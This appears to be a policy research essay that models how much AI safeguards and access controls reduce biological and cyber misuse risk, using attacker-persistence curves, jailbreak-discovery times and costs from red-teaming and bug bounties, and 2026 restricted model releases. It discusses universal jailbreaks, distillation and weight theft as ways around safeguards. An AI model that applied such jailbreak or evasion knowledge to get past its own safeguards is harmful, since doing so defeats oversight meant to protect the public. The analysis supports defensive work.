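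p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success with the unprotected model and p_post is the chance with safeguards. For example, a project that needs 90 answers at one a day takes 90 days. If getting past safeguards adds a day to each answer, the project takes 180 days.

The third ingredient is the distribution of time that attackers will spend before they stop, f(t). The risk is then

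R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage per success. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers who stop at different times.

A survey that Righetti used can illustrate the integral. Its median respondent gave science graduates working without AI help a 0.8 percent chance of making a virus in a laboratory after three months, 3.5 percent after six months and 7 percent after twelve. Suppose that, of those who start, 16 percent stop between three and six months, 8 percent stop between six and twelve, and 8 percent continue longer. The average chance of success would then be about 1 percent. People who last at least six months would make up 16 percent of those who start but account for 87 percent of the successes.

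The company calculates R for a world without the model, with the unprotected model, and with the protected one, which gives the uplift that remains. (The printed formula for the world without the model contains the success curve for the unprotected model, evidently by mistake.)

### Which inputs are measured

The company directly measures only one of the seven inputs, the time that safeguards add. Even that involves some judgement, because the company has to extrapolate beyond the test, and its testers can't try illegal ways around identity checks. Experts use tests of the model's capabilities to estimate how fast a novice would progress with the unprotected model and how many answers a day the novice would use. They have to judge the other four inputs, which are the number of attempts, the damage per success, the chance of success without AI, and the time attackers will spend.

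The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply the risk equally with and without safeguards, so they cancel out of the proportional reduction. Misjudging either can put the estimated risk on the wrong side of the company's threshold, but it doesn't change whether the safeguards halve that risk. Misjudging how long attackers will persist affects both the estimated risk and the proportional reduction.

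Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They recommend cautious values, but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly. They assume that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes. An AI system that let novices do something they could never have learned alone would violate that assumption.

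### How long attackers keep going

Righetti has made the most detailed estimate of how long attackers persist. Of the people who spend at least a month trying to make a biological weapon, Righetti expects 32 percent to continue for three months, 16 percent for six, 8 percent for twelve and 4 percent for twenty-four, so the number who remain halves each time the duration doubles.

Now suppose that an attack takes a novice twelve months without AI and three months with an unprotected model. The share who would last long enough to finish rises from 8 to 32 percent. Safeguards that add three months bring the project to six months and the share to 16 percent, which is half the share with the unprotected model but still twice the share with no model. The safeguards would have to add nine months to cancel the model's effect completely.

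If ten people a year make a serious start, and each one who finishes has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the annual risk is 0.8 percent without the model and 3.1 percent with the model unprotected. A three-month delay lowers the second figure to 1.6 percent. The expected number of successes, λ, is small in all three cases, so the risk falls almost in proportion to the number of people who finish.

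A three-month delay restores only a third of the time that the model saved, but it removes two thirds of the attackers that the model added. The early months of delay remove the most attackers because that is when most people drop out. For the same reason, a fixed delay removes a smaller share of attackers when the project is already long. Extending a project from twelve months to fifteen removes only a fifth of the attackers who would have finished.

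That last result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The table compares Righetti's estimates with a curve that matches them at three and six months but has a thinner tail, so very persistent attackers are rarer. On this second curve, half of the remaining attackers give up every three months.

| Months of work needed | Share who last, Righetti's estimates | Share who last, thinner tail |
|---|---|---|
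| 3 | 32% | 32% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| 12 | 8% | 4% |
| 15 | 6.4% | 2% |
| 24 | 4% | 0.25% |

With the thinner tail, going from twelve months to fifteen removes half of the attackers instead of a fifth. The survey medians that Righetti cites lie between the two curves at the longer durations. They are about 35, 15, 5 and 1 percent for three, six, twelve and twenty-four months, which implies that the same increase would remove between a third and two fifths of the attackers. An appendix to the same report lists the experts' medians as 50, 20 and 8 percent for the first three durations, so the survey gives only a rough estimate of the curve.

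The historical evidence is also thin. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who helped with the report, estimated from public accounts how long past plots took to prepare. Of 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least 46 percent lasted three months and 23 percent lasted a year. Police ended many plots, so some plotters would have continued for longer. But people who gave up after a few weeks probably went unnoticed. Righetti also looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses, but only as a rough check.

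Righetti's range implies that doubling the time a project takes could remove anywhere from about 30 to 65 percent of attackers. A three-month delay to a three-month project could therefore be a modest obstacle or a large one.

### Is there a point at which attackers give up?

Neither curve in the table has a threshold at which most attackers give up. There would be one if attackers had similar amounts of patience. For example, if nearly all of them would give up between seven and eleven months in, lengthening a three-month project to six months would stop almost nobody, but lengthening it to twelve would stop almost everybody. The case studies can't rule this out, because 13 plots are too few to show whether many attackers give up at about the same point.

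A threshold seems more likely for attackers who want money, because they have no reason to spend more than they expect to earn. Righetti suggests that many attackers who want mass death may choose easier weapons, such as conventional explosives, over a long biological project.

Strengthening safeguards stops reducing risk once bypassing them takes longer than the time the model saves, because a sensible attacker will then ignore the model. In the example, this happens at nine months of delay, when using the model takes as long as the twelve months the attacker would need without AI. Clymer and colleagues' formula does not include this limit. With a long enough delay, it gives a lower risk for a protected model than for no model at all, which could happen only if attackers kept wasting time on the safeguards.

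It is also unclear whether an hour spent on jailbreaks discourages people as much as an hour of other work. Some people may give up after a few refusals, while others may look for jailbreaks in the evenings or while they wait for an experiment, and lose little time. Clymer and colleagues add the two kinds of time, and nobody seems to have tested whether attackers weigh them equally.

### One person pays and everyone benefits

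All of these calculations assume that each attacker has to get past the safeguards alone. A universal jailbreak undermines this in two ways.

A universal jailbreak saves time and effort for the person who finds it, because they do the work once instead of once per answer. In the earlier example, getting 90 answers took 90 extra days, but if a universal jailbreak took 30 hours to find, the delay would be less than a week. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, add that novices can't check a model's answers themselves, so they need a jailbreak that reliably gets accurate ones.

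A universal jailbreak can also save other attackers time, because the finder can publish it. The number of people searching therefore matters more than any one attacker's patience. If a jailbreak takes 1,700 hours of searching on average, a lone attacker would need about ten months of full-time work. A thousand hobbyists who each spend an hour a day would find it in about two days, and the finder might post it online. The project in the example would then take every attacker three months again.

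How much this matters depends on how quickly the developer patches the jailbreak. Suppose an attacker needs steady help for three months, keeps every discovery secret, and takes 30 hours to find each universal jailbreak. The table assumes a 40-hour working week.

| Each jailbreak works for | Jailbreaks needed | Total search time | Length of project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole project | 1 | 30 hours | 3.2 months |
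| A month | 3 | 90 hours | 3.5 months |
| A week | 13 | 390 hours | 5.3 months |
| A day | 90 | 2,700 hours | 18.6 months |

With daily patches, the attacker would finish sooner without AI. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical company updates its models every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that its classifiers detect, researchers report for a reward, or it buys on black markets. But a patch helps much less if the attacker can collect months' worth of answers in one day. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices gain nothing from asking faster than they can use the answers. This is plausible for troubleshooting, where the questions depend on what has just gone wrong, but less so for general planning. A patch may also miss slightly altered versions of the same jailbreak.

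If patches don't fix a failure, the company promises to bring the risk back under control within a month of a warning that it will exceed the threshold. If it can't repair the safeguards, it restricts access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, but they test it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk crosses the threshold three months later, because attackers still have to do the rest of the work.

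A month of unrestricted access still adds risk. If AI makes work four times as fast, an attacker with a twelve-month project can do four months' worth of work in that month and the remaining eight months' worth alone. The project then takes nine months, and on Righetti's curve a third more people would complete it. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, which seems more likely for a cyberattack than for a biological one.

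Recent cases show that responses to jailbreaks can be fast but hard to verify. After the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying the final version. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow set of cyber requests. The article also argues that developers can't patch jailbreaks they don't know about, so outside researchers need better ways to report them.

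### How long jailbreaks take to find

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best-known measurements of how long it takes to jailbreak a model. The Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. They needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked one leading model's answers about biological misuse. With another leading model, released six months later, they had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

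Seven hours is still only about one working day. Added to a three-month project, it would deter little more than one attacker in a hundred on Righetti's curve. But that is how long experts took, and the Institute expects a novice to take far longer. If a novice took 50 times as long, the delay would be about two months, and 40 percent fewer attackers would finish. The estimate of risk depends on how much longer novices take than experts, but nobody has published a good measurement of this.

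The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the Institute needed five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but ten minutes to break its safeguards against other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The Institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. In 2026 its researchers took six hours to develop the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

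Anthropic tested its classifiers with many more people. For the 2025 version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got a model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Those classifiers also blocked many harmless requests. A more practical version refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 percent for the model alone, but it increased computing costs by about 24 percent.

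That result did not last. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation turned up one universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues later retested that generation alongside three newer designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

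| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Judges question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Same, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the one against the second system took 100 hours. The final version adds about a thirtieth as much computation as the previous generation did.

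These figures suggest steady progress, but the final version had the shortest test. If it were no better than the previous generation, testers would be expected to find about four high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts, with a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Despite the zeros in the last column, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

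The only flaw found in the final version took its finder 30 hours, but testers spent 1,736 hours in all, so the average time per flaw was about ten months of full-time work. The larger figure is a better guide to how long a typical attacker working alone would need, because it includes the people who searched and found nothing. Testers found no universal jailbreaks, so their results give only a lower limit on the average time to find one. If that average were 580 hours, testers would have had about a 5 percent chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. Even 580 hours is more than three months of full-time work, and on Righetti's curve a delay of that length would halve the number of people who complete a three-month project.

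Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore save less time than they would with an unprotected model. Developers can also weaken the help on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, biology requests flagged by Fable 5's classifiers go to a less capable model, though this also inconveniences legitimate biologists.

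When software searches for jailbreaks, the cost of finding one may be a better measure of resistance than hours of human effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the domains tested and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

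FAR.AI cautions that these figures apply to an attacker with little skill, and that an expert could find many more ways around the safeguards. AI Frontiers reports that other researchers have found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Even $14,000 is less than half of the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues set for a novice. That cost would stop attackers who have less money or need it for the rest of the attack, but only until someone else pays to find a jailbreak and publishes it.

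## Access controls: limiting who can use a model

A published jailbreak is useful only to people who can send requests to the model. Access controls reduce the number of people who can, delay their access, or give different people different versions of the model.

An *identity check* confirms that customers are who they say they are. It lowers the number of attackers, because some will not give their real names, and it makes bans harder to evade. But it doesn't reveal a customer's intentions, so an attacker with genuine documents and no criminal record will pass.

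In a *vetted-user programme*, the developer asks applicants what they do and why they need the model, and admits only some of them, such as biosecurity researchers or companies that defend computer networks. This excludes attackers who lack the right job or qualifications but still lets in those who have them.

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a model to a small group first and to the public later. This delays attackers without permanently reducing their number. In Righetti's AI scenario, each month of delay would prevent about 0.1 percentage points of risk.

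A developer can also let everyone use its best model but *route* risky requests to a weaker one. The number of attackers stays the same, but each gets less help. Routing delays attackers by keeping them one model generation behind, but it can't remove the risk that the weaker model adds.

*Protecting the weights* means preventing anyone from stealing a copy of the model. It limits how many attackers can use the model without restrictions, and the other controls depend on it.

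### If only biologists got the help

Righetti's figures show how much selection could achieve. Suppose only the 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology were allowed to use the model in the AI scenario. Righetti does not work out this case, so the results here come from multiplying the point values in the earlier table.

If only biology PhDs can use the model, its help doubles each PhD's chance of making a virus, which raises the annual risk from PhDs from 0.12 to 0.24 percent. Everyone else has the same chance of success as without AI and adds 0.05 percent. The total annual risk is 0.29 percent, compared with 1.4 percent if everyone can use the model and 0.17 percent if nobody can.

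The rule blocks more than 99.9 percent of the people Righetti counts from using the model and removes about 90 percent of the risk that AI adds.

This calculation assumes that vetting is perfect, that nobody gets in through a stolen or borrowed account, and that no other AI model offers the same help. It also assumes that people without access are no more inclined to attack than they would be if the model did not exist.

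Vetting will not be perfect in practice. If a share x of the attackers outside the programme get the help anyway, the rule removes about 0.9 × (1 − x) of AI's added risk:

| Outside attackers who get the help anyway | Annual risk | Share of AI's added risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.40% | 81% |
| 25% | 0.56% | 67% |
| 50% | 0.84% | 45% |
| 100% | 1.4% | 0% |

The benefit shrinks in proportion to the share of outside attackers who get in, so a programme that lets in one in ten is still worth having. An attacker who finds equally good help in an open-weight model counts as having got in. The first column refers to attackers, not the general public, because attackers have more reason to look for a stolen account, and a small number of stolen accounts could give a large share of them access.

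### Insiders

Vetting is least effective against an attacker who is a qualified biologist. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax at a US Army laboratory. Ivins died in 2008 without facing trial, and a later review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the investigators were right, the attacker had the qualifications that an access programme for biodefence researchers would require.

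Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so Righetti does not count the letters as an epidemic. The letters are evidence that a specialist may be willing to attack, but not that a specialist could cause a pandemic.

Insiders can also give believable reasons for their requests. Righetti considers PhDs more likely than other people to get past DNA suppliers' checks, partly because they can do this. The same reasons would probably satisfy whoever runs a vetting programme.

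The benefit of restricting the model to PhDs depends on how many biologists would attack. At the top of Righetti's range, 3 per million PhDs a year, the restriction would leave an annual risk of 2.5 percent, compared with 3.5 percent under open access and 1.3 percent without AI. It would remove 47 percent of the risk AI adds, compared with 99 percent at the bottom of the range.

A real programme could be much smaller than the one in the example. Suppose it admits 5,000 of the 150,000 PhDs. If its members are typical of PhDs, 0.3 percent of AI's added risk remains. If PhDs planning an attack are ten times as likely as other PhDs to become members, about 3 percent remains. Admitting fewer people therefore helps even if the vetting is poor at detecting bad intentions.

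Background checks would catch some insiders. In two studies of lone attackers that Righetti cites, 21 and 26 percent had told other people specific details of their plans. References from colleagues might reveal such remarks, but most of the attackers had made none that the researchers knew of. Another study found that lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, and 80 percent were arrested more than a year after. A criminal records check at enrolment would therefore miss many people who were already preparing an attack, and no check at enrolment can detect a plan that a member forms later.

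Developers can also monitor what members do with the model. In Righetti's AI scenario, the model doubles a PhD's chance of success, so monitoring that stopped half of the insiders who used it would cancel the added risk of giving it to them. Insiders who expected to be caught could avoid the model, but then they would lose its help. Monitoring is difficult because a biologist's dangerous questions may look much like those that biologists ask at work.

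### Restricted releases in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that about 50 partners received it through Project Glasswing, a programme for strengthening defences before attackers had similar tools. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls this "differential access", which means giving defenders a capability before others get it.

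Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines how far ahead of earlier models the restricted model, Mythos Preview, was. A cyberattack usually involves finding a flaw in software and then writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI combined the results of about 15 tests, most of them on exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent range of three to 13 months. It was less clear that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws, so the restriction mainly withheld help with writing exploits.

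Such a lead does not last. According to mtslive's *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, Anthropic expected other laboratories to produce models of this level within six to 12 months. The newsletter adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos by some measures. According to Epoch AI, some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Glasswing partners received, and others used tests that had become too easy to tell the two models apart.

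Anthropic kept the capability from the public for nine weeks. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as the company's first model of this class for general use. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The delay therefore also gave Anthropic time to build the safeguards Fable 5 needed.

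Fable 5 relies heavily on routing. When its classifiers detect a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A biologist would see it happen far more often, because Anthropic chose to route most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer certain that blocking those was enough.

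Routing makes such a broad filter easier to justify, because a harmless user whose request triggers it still gets an answer from a capable model instead of a refusal. Even so, Anthropic acknowledged that the filter was stricter than it would like and would frustrate some users.

Anthropic removes some of the safeguards for vetted users. Glasswing partners get help with hacking. The biology programme announced at the launch removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps those against cyberattacks. An insider in one programme therefore gets unrestricted help in only one field. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests.

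Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic again released one model, Fable 5.1, to the public and limited another, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

OpenAI has a programme similar to Glasswing, called Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model, and another called Rosalind Biodefense. Ben_N wants an analysis of how well Glasswing and Rosalind Biodefense keep out risky members, and lists stolen accounts, coercion and leaked answers among the ways they could fail. Ben_N also recalls reading that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through a private Discord group. That could happen even if the partners were properly vetted.

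### The government's part

The US government now influences who gets new models and when. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that an order issued in June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic had to cut off all users because, as Ben_N notes, it could not reliably tell which were US persons. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Better identity checks might have let it keep serving its American customers, so such checks can make a restriction narrower as well as harder to evade.

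Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI also objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default.

The government had approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A 12-day delay prevents very little misuse by itself, so its value depends on whether testers find a serious problem or defenders fix one in that time.

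Later that month, the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He objects to a president doing so in secret, without rules from Congress or court review, because the president could then give early access to political allies and deny it to opponents. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the government is choosing partners in a way that lowers the risk of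 misuse.

### Why one theft undoes every other control

Identity checks, vetting, routing, classifiers and bans all depend on requests passing through computers that the developer or its business partners control. Someone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere, without these controls. As with an open-weight model, the thief can train away its refusals, and the developer can't repair the copy or take it back.

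Most failures of access control are smaller than theft of the weights. A stolen password gives one attacker access until the developer notices, and a jailbreak works until the developer fixes it. Theft of the weights defeats all the access controls at once, like the shared flaw that defeats all of Lohn's defences, and adding more controls on the developer's servers does not help.

How many attackers benefit from stolen weights depends on what the thief does with them. If a government steals the weights and keeps them secret, one more attacker has the model, though probably a powerful one. If the thief publishes them, the model becomes open-weight and available to anyone. In the example of the vetted biologists, publication would raise the annual risk from 0.29 to 1.4 percent.

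Suppose open-weight models would catch up in six months anyway. Over those six months, the risk is 0.15 percent if only biologists have access, and 0.69 percent if a thief publishes the weights on the first day. A 5 percent chance of such a theft would raise the overall risk to about 0.17 percent. The chance of theft would have to be about 27 percent to double the risk. Vetting therefore still reduces the risk even if the weights are imperfectly protected. But even with perfect vetting, a 5 percent chance of theft would contribute about 0.03 percentage points of risk, which only better protection of the weights can reduce.

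Attackers can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, they send a model a very large number of requests and train another model on the answers. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distill its Claude models, and warns that the copies could reach the public without suitable safeguards. Fable 5 therefore routes requests to Opus 4.8 when its classifiers detect distillation. Distillation is harder to control than ordinary misuse because each request may look harmless, and the people sending them may have no interest in weapons.

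Ben_N argues that restrictions should be stricter when a decision is harder to reverse. That is a reason to spend heavily on preventing theft of a model's weights, and to require stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes them than before it offers access through its own servers.

### Keeping tools from defenders

Restricting a model also keeps it from people who would use it for protection. Ben_N warns that broad or permanent restrictions would make society less resilient and concentrate power in a few companies and governments. Ben_N also cites the researcher Eli Lifland's point that if developers keep using a model internally while the public has only weaker ones, society gets less warning of what AI can do and less time to adapt.

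Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how much a restriction slows attackers and defenders. The formula r/(r + d), from the discussion of what delay is worth, gives the chance that an attack comes before an adequate defence. Suppose a defence against engineered epidemics would take ten years on average and Righetti's figures hold throughout. The chance that an attack comes first is then about 12 percent with open access and about 3 percent if only biologists have access.

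If restricting access also made the defence take twice as long, the chance would rise to between 5 and 6 percent, still less than half the chance under open access. The defence would have to take almost five times as long to cancel the benefit. A restriction that slowed attackers and defenders by the same factor would achieve nothing, and a programme that admits very few biologists, or takes years to admit them, could come closer to that outcome than the example does.

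Early access for defenders is meant to avoid this problem. Defenders get the model months before attackers do, and Ben_N favours this as long as general release follows. The approach suits software because a few suppliers can protect many people. When a company fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who never had access to the model.

The early results of Glasswing are encouraging but hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already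 used other AI tools.

Schneier calls the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, but it can be publicity and still support defensive work. The delay may have been useful even if older models could have found many of the same flaws, because defenders who search with any model before attackers can easily write exploits still have a head start.

That head start helps only to the extent that defenders fix the flaws they find. Attackers can still use any flaw that remains, and organisations that install updates late will still have the flaws those updates fix when attackers get a comparable model.

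The same few months are less useful in biology. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 made parts of the company's drug design work about ten times as fast, but a promising design still has to be tested in trials and manufactured before it protects anyone. A biological defence programme therefore needs to give researchers access for years, so careful vetting and monitoring matter more than in a short staged release.
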